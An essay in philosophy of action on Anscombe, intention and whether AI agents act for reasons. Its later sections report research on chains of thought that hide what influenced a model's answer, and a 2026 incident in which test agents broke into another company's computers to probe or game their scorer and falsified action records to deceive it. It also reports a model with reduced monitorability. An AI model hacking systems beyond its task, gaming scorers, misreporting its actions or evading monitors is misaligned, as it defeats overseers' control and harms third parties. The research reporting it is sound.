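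All three can agree that the charity should keep the money and that the man is vain. A theorist who wants only those two judgments can leave the matter open, as Rawls advised. But a theorist who says, as Hursthouse does, that an action is right if it is what a virtuous person would characteristically do has to decide whether the action here is giving the money or showing off, because a virtuous person might well give the money but would not show off.

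Sandis finds it ironic that Ross and his Oxford colleague H. A. Prichard, who belonged to the school that Anscombe attacked, paid more attention to what actions are than most moral theorists have since. In 1930 Ross observed that a man who packs and posts a book back to a friend, as he promised, is also keeping a promise, and that what he does is right only because it keeps a promise. Anscombe therefore couldn't fairly complain that English moralists had no philosophy of action, only that theirs was inadequate.

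### Two critics of the wider diagnosis

Other critics focus on her claim that the moral "ought" is an empty remnant of belief in divine law. Irwin (2023), in *The Philosophy and History of the Moral ‘Ought’*, finds nothing in the claim worth keeping. He argues that she is inconsistent about what survived, describing it sometimes as the old concept and sometimes as a word that has kept its force but lost its content. She also gives no argument for her assertion that "morally ought" now has only this force.

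He also thinks her history is wrong. Thomas Aquinas distinguished what people owe because a law constrains them from what they owe "out of the rightness of virtue". The later scholastic Francisco Suárez held that when a law forbids something because it is bad, the law adds a special obligation to a duty people already had. So these Christians did not mean "God's law requires it" when they said someone ought to do something, and a person who stops believing in God can still mean by "ought" what they meant.

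Irwin doubts that "ought" has a special moral sense. He imagines that Beth and Clara both tell Albert he ought to look after his health. Beth's reason is that he wants to be a snooker champion, and Clara's is that his young children depend on him. Although their reasons differ, they may be saying the same thing when they tell him he ought to do it.

All these arguments concern the second thesis. They affect the first only if it depends on the second, as Roger Crisp's interpretation, reported by Cremaschi, suggests it does. Crisp thinks that Anscombe accepted much of what Hare and his allies said about the force of "ought", and concluded that a word with only force is no use in serious moral philosophy. On this reading, she thought philosophers should therefore turn to moral psychology, unless they are Christians, who already know what to do. If that were her only reason for turning to moral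 psychology, Irwin would have removed it.

But she had another reason. Her argument about the unjust man does not mention the moral "ought", and restoring the word would not help much. A philosopher who says that cheating the grocer is morally wrong still has to say why, just as Clara had to give Albert a reason. Irwin may have shown that we can sensibly call the cheat's conduct morally wrong, but this doesn't explain what is bad about it.

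Anscombe hoped that philosophers could go from studying action and intention to studying virtue before they began ethics. Irwin suspects that this is impossible even in Aristotle, because the virtues aim at an end that is worth pursuing for human beings, one they *ought* to pursue. If he is right, philosophers need ethics as soon as they reach virtue. Foot faced a similar difficulty when she had to count the pursuit of good ends as part of flourishing. The study of action could still come first, but it wouldn't lead to an account of virtue without ethics.

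### The chairman and the environment

Joshua Knobe's experiments raise a more basic doubt, because they suggest that the concept of intentional action may already involve moral judgement. For "Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language" (2003), he gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. The other story is the same except that the programme helps the environment, which the chairman says he doesn't care about at all.

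Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar difference among 42 people who read about a lieutenant who wants his squad to take a hill. When taking the hill would move soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said the lieutenant put them there intentionally. When it would move them out of the line of fire, 30% said he took them out intentionally.

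The chairman result is one of the most secure in this field. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with nearly 8,000 people in many countries for the Many Labs 2 project (2018). On a scale from one to seven, average agreement that the chairman acted intentionally was about 5.3 when the side effect was harmful and 2.2 when it was helpful. But the result may not be universal. Erin Robbins and colleagues (2017) tested people in eight cultures and found that those in rural communities in Samoa and Vanuatu were more likely to call the good side effect intentional than the bad one.

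Anscombe held that the hired man at the pump did not poison the household intentionally. He is very like the chairman, so most of the people in the park would presumably disagree with her. Because she took her evidence from how people ordinarily speak, this disagreement is awkward for her, but how awkward depends on why they answer as they do.

Knobe's own explanation is that moral judgement is part of the concept, so people who answer this way are using the word correctly. He and Dean Pettit (2009) compared this with calling a drink cold. We call coffee at room temperature cold but beer at the same temperature warm, because we expect coffee to be hotter. Similarly, we expect people to oppose harming the environment, so a chairman who is indifferent seems comparatively willing to harm it. We also expect people to favour helping it, so his indifference to helping seems grudging. Pettit and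 Knobe found similar differences in whether people said that an agent had "decided" on a side effect or was "in favour of" it.

Other psychologists, including Mark Alicke, think that blame distorts people's use of a nonmoral concept. On this view, people are annoyed with the chairman and say whatever makes him sound worse. If emotion caused this distortion, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex should show less of a difference, since their emotional responses are weaker. Liane Young and colleagues (2006) found that these patients answer much as other people do. That counts against the emotional explanation, but people might be biased without being upset.

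Fred Adams and Annie Steadman (2004) proposed that people's answers depend on what a denial would suggest in conversation. Saying that the chairman did *not* harm the environment intentionally sounds like an excuse, so people who don't want to excuse him avoid saying it. Some of the best evidence for this kind of view comes from Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle (2010). When they let people choose among several descriptions, including that the chairman *knowingly* harmed the environment, few chose to say that he did it intentionally. Knobe's explanation doesn't easily account for this result. But denying that somebody was "in favour of" a harm less clearly excuses him, so conversation may not explain everything that Pettit and Knobe found.

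The difference may not concern morality at all. Edouard Machery (2008) described a man who orders the largest smoothie in a shop. The assistant tells him either that it comes in a commemorative cup or that the price has gone up by a dollar, and in both cases he says he doesn't care. 45% of participants said he got the cup intentionally, and 95% said he paid the extra dollar intentionally. Nobody thinks it immoral to pay an extra dollar. Perhaps people call a side effect intentional when they see it as a drawback that someone accepts to get what he wants.

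If blame distorts people's answers, Anscombe's advice is good, because philosophers who want to understand intention should keep their moral feelings out of it. If conversation explains the answers, the advice still holds, though her followers would have to be more careful about treating what people say as evidence of what they mean. Only Knobe's explanation undermines it. If he is right, the two chairmen differ in whether they acted intentionally only because harming the environment is bad and helping it is good, and a philosopher who had banished ethics *totally* could not tell them apart.

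A partial ban might be enough for her. An anthropologist can describe what people in a village count as an insult without being insulted herself. Similarly, a philosopher can report that people's use of "intentionally" depends on their moral views without deciding which of those views are true. The standards that affect how people use the word may not even be moral. In another of Knobe's studies, a chairman in Nazi Germany adopts a plan that happens to break a racial identification law. People tend to say that he broke the law intentionally, though they presumably think it good that he broke it.

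Anscombe could not so easily keep her argument from "this killing was intentional" to "this is murder", and so to "don't do it". If people call a killing intentional partly because they already think it wrong, her argument is circular. Another finding may provide a way out. Fewer people say the chairman had the *intention* of harming the environment than say he harmed it intentionally. The prohibition on murder could then rest on what a killer aims at, as an end or as a means, which people might be able to judge without first condemning him. But Anscombe would then have to separate acting intentionally from having an intention, which she had kept together in the case of the man at the pump.

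## Can an AI system act for reasons?

Anscombe, Davidson and Bratman developed their accounts of action by thinking about people. Whether the accounts also apply to machines has become a practical question, because companies now sell software that seems to run errands. A *language model* is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. It writes by adding one word or part of a word at a time. A *language-model agent* combines such a model with software that lets it work on a task. The model writes a plan and then a command, such as a web search. The software runs the command and returns the result, and the model writes its next command. This repeats until the model finishes the task or stops without finishing it.

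Suppose Priya asks an AI agent to get her to Leeds by noon on Saturday, and it looks up the trains and buys a ticket for the 9.15. If a human assistant had bought the ticket, we would say his reason was that the 9.15 arrives before noon. Whether we can say the same of the AI agent depends on what acting for a reason requires.

### Buying a ticket

If causalism is true, the agent needs states that work as a desire and a belief, and these states must cause the purchase in the right way. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that, on a wide range of theories, language-model agents can have beliefs and desires. For example, some philosophers hold that believing something is just being disposed to behave and think in certain ways, and an agent can be disposed to pick trains that arrive before noon. The theory least favourable to machines is that a belief must work in the same detailed way as human beliefs,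 because a language model differs so much from a brain.

The desire and the belief must also move the agent to act, as in Nora's case. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked for evidence of this in 200 runs of the language model gpt-oss-20b through a small maze with a key and a locked door. At each step the model received the maze drawn in text characters, reasoned in writing, and chose a direction. The researchers used *probes*, simple programs trained to extract information from a model's internal activity. Before the model began to reason, the probes correctly identified whether it had the key in every test case and located the model within one square of its true position 95.5% of the time. Yet in three cases the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked, that the way was blocked.

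The researchers also tried to change the model's moves. When they gave it reasoning text from a different decision, its move followed that text. When they edited its internal activity, they had little control over the move. So a model can contain the information that a causalist would call a belief without acting on it. The experiment is less informative about desires. The researchers inferred what the model valued from its moves, and these inferred values predicted only 45.2% of new moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. When the model seemed to act against its beliefs and values, the researchers may sometimes have misidentified its values.

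Bratman's theory requires the agent to have stable plans. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) follows the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque in defining intention as "choice with commitment". Once the agent has settled on the 9.15, it should work out how to pay, rule out bookings that clash with it, and check that the payment went through. Programmers have long built this into software. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes a design inspired by Bratman, in which a program stores its beliefs, desires and intentions separately. A language-model agent can likewise keep its plan in a file, but the plan is an intention in Bratman's sense only if the agent treats the matter as settled.

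Okcu and colleagues do measure something they call commitment, by repeatedly interrupting the model's reasoning, forcing it to choose a move, and finding the point after which its choice no longer changed. This point typically came about halfway through, after six changes of preference on average. But a preference that has stopped changing isn't yet an intention. Priya might have preferred Leeds to the kitchen all Monday without deciding to go. The model also received no record of its earlier moves, so it had to work out what to do afresh at every step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, notes that there is still little evidence about how memory, tools and action affect whether such systems have minds.

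Anscombe would ask whether the agent has practical knowledge. If the payment fails, an agent that logs its purchases should correct the log, as the detective corrects his list, and try again, as the shopper goes back for butter. Software can do both, but that isn't enough for practical knowledge. The agent must also know without observation that it is buying a ticket, and its understanding of what it is doing must make the purchase a way of getting Priya to Leeds rather than a test of the payment page. An agent can readily write an answer to the question "Why?", but its answers may not be reliable.

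Other philosophers hold the *enactivist* view, which bases agency on the way living things maintain themselves. Fourie (2026) summarises it in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, without relying on an observer to define the boundary. It must have norms that come from its own conditions of existence, as a plant's need for water does. It must also actively regulate how it interacts with its environment. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, applied these conditions and concluded that current language models are not agents.

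This explains why nothing seems to be at stake for Priya's agent, which will be no worse off if she misses her train, but it doesn't show that the agent can't act for a reason. People often act for reasons that have nothing to do with their own survival, and a hunger striker acts against it. An enactivist can answer that only a creature with needs could come to care about anything else. That may be how people came to have reasons, but the enactivist would need a further argument to show that there is no other way.

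### Chess computers and thermostats

We take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance* towards something when we predict what it will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is by definition an intentional system, and that we shouldn't look for anything hidden beyond that. We can better predict what Priya's agent will do if the 9.15 sells out by assuming that it wants to get her there by noon than by studying the billions of numbers inside the model.

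People take this stance too readily. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people watched an animation of simple moving shapes and described them as chasing, fighting and escaping. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot, attributed understanding to it based on superficial cues. Dennett's test excludes many such cases, because a story about an angry triangle doesn't help us predict what the triangle will do in another film.

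List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, makes a more careful case for attributing agency. He says that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from, and has beliefs and goals that make the difference to what it does. He argues that a deterministic program can have alternatives at the level at which we describe it as choosing. He thinks we have good reason to regard many AI systems as intentional agents, though he doesn't aim to settle whether any current system has free will. Unlike Dennett, he treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

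One obvious objection is that we can take the stance towards a thermostat, which "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" that it is colder. List replies that we should regard something as an agent only if this explains its behaviour clearly better than any alternative. We can instead explain a thermostat as a mechanical device, and a chess computer as a rule that leads from each position to the next. But this rule is to make whichever move scores best on the computer's measure of a good position, and List concedes in a footnote that one might say the rule still contains the goal under another name.

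A language model is also a rule, one that takes a text and gives probabilities for the next word. On List's account, the difference is that nobody could practically explain an agent's behaviour by using such a rule. But what we can practically explain depends partly on our abilities, and Priya would not stop acting for reasons if neuroscientists learned to predict all her movements from her brain. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency must be relative to a frame of reference. List could accept this, since velocity is also relative to a frame and is still real, but he would then have to say which frame to use for a language model.

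The intentional stance also doesn't tell us which reason an agent acted on. We could have used either Nora's kindness or her interest in Tom's cottage to predict that she would drive him to the hospital. List's requirement that beliefs and goals make the difference is more useful here. A belief or goal meets this requirement if the agent would not have acted without it, and would also have acted with it in similar circumstances. Researchers can test this by changing the belief or goal and observing what the agent does, as Okcu and colleagues tried to do.

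### Throwing dice

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not agents in the sense that matters for moral responsibility. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to something is morally responsible.
2. Such an agent needs *intrinsic intentionality*, meaning states that are about something for the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
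3. An agent of this kind has free will in the sense that responsibility requires.
4. Language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and this relation to their actions.
5. So they are not morally responsible.

Keshet compares a language model to a thermometer. The reading "22°C" is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a thermometer that gives a wrong reading is faulty but not mistaken.

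The title refers to how a model writes. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Keshet is right that this is no more a choice than a throw of dice is, but that tells us little about whether an AI system can act for reasons. The software can instead take the most probable word every time. Priya's agent would still buy a ticket, and we could still ask whether it had a reason. A man who tosses a coin to choose between two equally convenient trains also has a reason to catch one of them.

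Keshet's more important claim is that a model only reproduces statistical patterns in human writing, so it doesn't respond to reasons. He supports this by saying that models learn to predict text that people wrote and don't sample their own output during training. That is true of the first stage of training, but developers now commonly add *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes its own attempts at a task and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that reinforcement learning is what distinguishes artificial systems that are agents from those that aren't. A system that learns from correct examples learns to match them, whereas one that learns by reinforcement can exploit the consequences of its outputs. If Butlin is right, Keshet has left out the stage of training that matters most.

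Keshet also replies to *functionalists*, who think that a state is a belief if it plays the right causal role, whatever the system is made of. He says that a model whose inputs and outputs match a person's need not have states that mean anything to it. But functionalists care about what happens between input and output, so this reply works only against people who look at behaviour alone. To answer functionalists, he would need to explain what intrinsic intentionality adds to a state that already does everything a belief does.

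Even if his argument succeeds, it shows only that language models are not morally responsible, and a creature can act for a reason without being responsible. A dog scratches at the door because it wants to go out, although it can't commit itself to anything. Keshet's best point concerns commitment. He says that a model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, with no ability to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. People are inconsistent too, but a friend can remind them of what they said. We would have to find out by experiment whether an agent with a lasting memory would respond to such a reminder, because we can't tell from the way it picks words.

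### Paying the man at the pump

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that makes such experiments possible. In the definition's simplest form, an agent intended to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had it been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process, he intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to light the fire if the money were coming anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still have wanted to light the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway.

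We can apply this to the man at the pump by inventing some values. The hired man earns 10 for pumping, he values the effort at -2, and he is indifferent to the poisoning. Pumping is therefore worth 8 to him and resting is worth 0. If he were sure to be paid either way, resting would be worth 10, so he would rest. He therefore intends to earn the pay. If the household were sure to be poisoned either way, resting would still be worth 0, so he would still pump. He therefore doesn't intend to poison them, which agrees with Anscombe. An unpaid assassin who values the poisoning at 20 gets 18 from pumping. If the household were sure to be poisoned either way, he would get 20 by resting, so he would rest. He therefore does intend to poison them.

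Now suppose that someone pays the assassin as well.

| | Pumps | Rests | Rests, pay guaranteed | Rests, poisoning guaranteed | Rests, both guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired man | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Unpaid assassin | 18 | 0 | (no pay) | 20 | (no pay) |
| Paid assassin | 28 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The assassin would now keep pumping even if the poisoning were guaranteed, because he would lose his wage by resting. The simple definition therefore implies that he doesn't intend to poison anyone, which is absurd, because being paid doesn't make him innocent. To handle such cases, Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would together make the alternative just as good, provided that no smaller part of the set would be enough. Here the set is the pay and the poisoning, so the assassin intends both. The last condition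 excludes side effects, such as wear on the pump handle.

A final refinement excludes outcomes that happen by luck. If a program recommends addictive videos to keep a user watching, it intends him to watch. This doesn't apply on evenings when he falls asleep with the app running, because the video would have played whatever the program recommended.

These calculations use the agent's own values and its own model of what causes what. Researchers can't easily inspect either in a machine, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if it changes what it does when someone else guarantees that outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree if the system always does what is best for its goals, however its circumstances change, and changes course only when it gains by doing so.

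### Bananas and aspirin

Ward and colleagues used the behavioural definition to interpret existing experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During one system's training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of this system, it still went to the end, so by that definition it had not intended to get the coin. A system trained with coins in many places did change its route.

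They also ran demonstrations on GPT-4, then a leading language model. They gave it the goal of making a user say "banana", and it steered a conversation about breakfast towards yellow fruit. GPT-4 stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana first, but carried on if he mentioned an apple. In another case, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Under the definition, this means GPT-4 intended to get him to seek help.

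In one demonstration that went wrong, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Guaranteeing his knowledge changed what GPT-4 did, so the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, and the same could be true in the ambulance example, since a sentence in a prompt can change a model's answer in many ways. Researchers would have to try many wordings that guarantee the same outcome to separate the effect of the guarantee from the other effects of the wording.

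The behavioural definition also applies to a thermostat, which stops heating a room if something else warms it. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as rationally pursuing goals. So we need to know, at least roughly, that something is an agent before we can use the definition to work out what it intends.

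Later proposals measure intention by degrees. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, introduces an "intention quotient" for systems that make decisions under uncertainty, to help decide who was responsible for an accident. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a Functional Intentionality Test, which scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time, and coherence. The average places the system in one of five levels, and regulators could require closer human oversight at higher levels. Because these features depend on design, a developer could lower a system's score, for example by giving it less memory.

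Chiappetta and Mahari say that nobody has validated the test, and they apply it only to an imaginary program for drafting contracts, which scores about 3.0. The test also averages its scores, which oddly means that a system with no stable purpose but full marks on everything else would score 3.2, the second-highest level of intentionality. That might be acceptable as a warning to regulators, but a system that pursues nothing in particular doesn't act for reasons.

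### What the calculations leave out

Ward and colleagues' definition of intention assumes that the agent has made a decision. Davidson's climber wanted to be rid of the weight on his rope, and would have had no reason to loosen his hold if the weight were going to fall anyway. But his hands opened from nerves. If we treat the loosening as his decision, then under the definition he intended to get rid of the weight. We can avoid this result only if we already know that he loosened his hold from nerves.

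The definition also can't describe Nora as Davidson did. Suppose she values Tom's comfort at 6, the cottage at 6 and the drive itself at −4. Driving is then worth 8 to her, and she would be as well off at home only if both outcomes were guaranteed anyway. The definition therefore implies that she intends both, even if she is driving only for Tom. It treats every valued outcome that helps to justify the drive as one of her reasons for driving.

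Anscombe would add that some reasons, such as backward-looking motives like revenge, don't concern an outcome. A man who plans to kill his brother's murderer may still set out after hearing that an illness will kill the murderer tonight. By the definition, he doesn't intend the murderer's death. One could say that he wants to do the killing himself, but no other action could bring that about, so the definition's guarantee can't be applied.

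Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on how the situation is described. Ward and colleagues draw a diagram of causes, and show that an agent can intend an outcome only if it lies on a path from the decision to something the agent values. Suppose the terror bomber needs civilians to seem dead. He intends their deaths if the diagram shows the bombs killing them and their deaths making them seem dead, but not if it shows the bombs separately causing the deaths and the appearance of death. The calculation can't determine which diagram is right, so the problem of closeness remains in the choice of diagram.

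The numbers leave out what an agent sees in the things it values. We can give a saucer of mud a value of 20 and predict everything a man will do to get it, but Anscombe would still want to know what he wants it for. The behavioural definition also doesn't require the agent to know anything about its own intentions. An observer could discover what the man at the pump intends by changing his pay and watching him, but the man doesn't have to find out that way. If an AI system could learn what it was doing only by studying its own behaviour, Anscombe would deny that it was acting intentionally.

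## When an AI system explains its action, are those its reasons?

Priya's agent can answer whenever someone asks it "Why?". Suppose the booking page marked the 9.15 as "recommended". Before buying the ticket, the agent wrote that the 9.15 would reach Leeds at 11.40, in time for noon. When Priya later asks why it chose that train, it says the 9.15 was the cheapest train that would get her there on time. But it might have chosen the 8.45 if the page had recommended that instead.

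Before buying, the agent wrote a *chain of thought*, text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers or acts. Its reply to Priya is an explanation it wrote afterwards, produced in the same way as any other text. Neither records the calculations inside the model. Researchers can trace some of these calculations, which might show what difference the word "recommended" made.

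A chain of thought can help produce an action, because the model reads what it has written before it chooses its next command. In the maze experiment by Okcu and colleagues, the model's move followed whatever reasoning text they gave it. The reply to Priya comes too late to have affected the purchase. So the chain of thought is more like the shopper's list than a report of what he did. But the list doesn't record everything that influenced him, such as one brand of butter being at eye level, and a chain of thought can also leave out influences on the model's action.

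### Carrying the one

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the model estimates the sum, while another works out its last digit exactly, and together they give 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

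Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to calculate internally without that help. If so, its explanation resembles those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who seemed to explain their choices using a theory of what usually causes a choice.

The same research found that a chain of thought sometimes matches the model's internal computation. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found internal activity representing the step it had written down, taking the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of it. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

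The researchers can test some of their findings by changing the model's internal representations. When Claude is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first represents Texas and then answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the intermediate step helped to produce the answer. Their failure to find a cosine calculation is weaker evidence that none took place, because the method captures only a fraction of what the model does, even on short prompts. In 2025 it took a person several hours to understand the results for a few dozen words, so nobody could have checked a long task this way.

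### A professor's opinion

Other researchers have tested chains of thought without looking inside the model. The best-known experiment is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises and extends. Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions and added one of six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or information the model was not supposed to have. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably made the difference. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint's influence.

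Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When the researchers used reinforcement learning that led models to exploit hints more, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 models that anyone can download, and the results varied much more. The rate at which models reported a hint's influence ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a newer DeepSeek model. Models were least likely to report the influence of hints that presented an answer as their own earlier one. The rates also depend on how responses are classified. When Young applied three classification methods to the same cases, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points. A higher rate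 in one study than in another therefore isn't enough to show that newer models explain themselves better.

Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for misleading reasoning without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. For example, it might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and also when asked whether the first is shorter. Models that reason at length before answering did better than others, but not perfectly.

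Priya would probably read only the agent's reply, which may tell her less than its chain of thought would. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint, and searched both the model's chain of thought and its reply for words related to the hint.

| Where words connected with the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
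| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned the hint in its answers, although its chain of thought did in 93% of cases. Young suspects that training, not an intention to deceive, causes this gap. If developers reward a model only for its answers, it may learn to leave out anything that would look suspicious in them.

The word search overstates how often chains of thought disclose what influenced the answer. It counts "the professor says C, but I should check" as an acknowledgement because the sentence contains the word "professor", even though it doesn't state that the professor's opinion decided the answer. The search could also miss a paraphrase. Its results are better evidence that the answers leave out an influence than that the chains of thought disclose it.

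### Noticing a change inside

Models can sometimes meet Nisbett and Wilson's standard by describing themselves more accurately than an observer does. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Binder and colleagues that models predict their own behaviour better than an observer with the same training does.

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a reason. They trained versions of GPT-4o to choose between options, such as flats, using random weights for each feature, so that natural light might matter twice as much as quiet. When asked how much each feature mattered, the models reported the weights fairly accurately, and further training improved their accuracy. Like the experiment in which people chose between homes, this one shows only what usually influences the choices.

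Most of the recent work tests the simpler ability to notice a change in internal activity. Researchers find the pattern of activity that a model has when it processes a concept, such as bread, add this pattern while the model is processing something else, and ask whether it notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can "in some circumstances" answer such questions correctly, though nothing like this happens to them in ordinary use. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the researchers removed the pattern before they asked. The text of the conversation was the same whether or not they had added one, so a model could do better than chance only by using what remained of the change inside it. With at least some prompts, the models' responses carried information about whether the researchers had added a pattern and which concept it represented.

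Zou and colleagues made the test easier to score. They showed three models a text with ten marked positions, added a concept at one position or at none, and asked where the change was. On average, the models named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. When the researchers instead added random disturbances of the same size, the models did worse than chance, so they weren't just detecting a large change.

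The researchers also found some of the model components that produce these reports. One group affects whether a model reports a change at all, and one or two later components help select the position it names. When the researchers made these later components attend to a different position, the models most often named that one instead.

These abilities are unreliable. When the researchers had changed nothing, the models' answers were correct in 63% to 89% of trials on average, but in one version of the task Llama falsely reported a change almost nine times out of ten. Zou and colleagues had also selected the concepts that the models located best in earlier trials. Critics argue that the models are only detecting an anomaly, and Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly in one's own internal state is a form of introspection.

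Even if they are right, noticing an added concept is like knowing without observation that your leg has jerked, which isn't practical knowledge. None of these experiments involves asking a model what it is doing or what for. Plunkett's comes closest, because a flat's natural light counts in favour of choosing it.

### Why the agents broke in

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents computer security tasks, and an automated scorer was to judge the results. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first said that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the case with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*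 (2026) concluded instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding how the scorer worked.

This is the problem about Nora and the cottage on a larger scale, since either motive could have led the agents to the same computers. METR had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included their chains of thought. It used AI systems to label the motives that 100 agents expressed around the time they joined the attack. The systems labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. They labelled the scorer as the *main* motive for around 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for roughly 30%.

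The agents' behaviour and circumstances support METR's conclusion too. They had already found a way to produce the answers the tasks required, and many had decided their task was impossible by the permitted method. But they thought the scorer would read through their work and fail them if they had cheated. Someone who already has the answers and keeps going is probably not after the answers alone, which is the idea behind Ward and colleagues' test of intention.

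METR understands that OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without breaking into anything. They acted on a false belief, as Nora did when the hospital had cancelled Tom's appointment.

METR says that it had no time to inspect the labels closely, and that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to come across something useful. The AI systems that did much of the analysis were often unreliable and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that about 5% of the attacking agents also used. METR couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. METR's conclusion about the attack as a whole is still reasonable, but it would be rash to rely on the label for any single agent.

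The chains of thought are probably better evidence here than in the experiments with hints. Some agents falsified parts of the record of their *actions* to test ways of deceiving the scorer, but they seemed uninterested in altering their chains of thought. METR isn't sure why. One possible explanation is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so they may not have learned to expect a scorer to look there. Many agents also wrote down things that didn't flatter them. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

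Investigators may not be able to rely on such candour in future. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the model's "monitorability has decreased" compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions, but still concludes that researchers need ways of checking a model that don't depend on its chain of thought.

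Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses "looped" components, which let a model do more of its work internally before it writes anything. Some safety experts worried more about other developers, who they feared would take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They did not claim that the technique necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor.

### What a mismatch shows

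The experiments don't establish whether models have reasons. A mismatch between a model's explanation and what moved it doesn't show that the model has no reasons and only writes what a person with reasons would write. People in the choice-blindness studies also gave reasons that could not have been theirs, and their choices were still intentional. But a hint that changes a model's answer isn't necessarily the model's reason for it, since the hint can cause the change just as a blown fuse causes the lights to go out.

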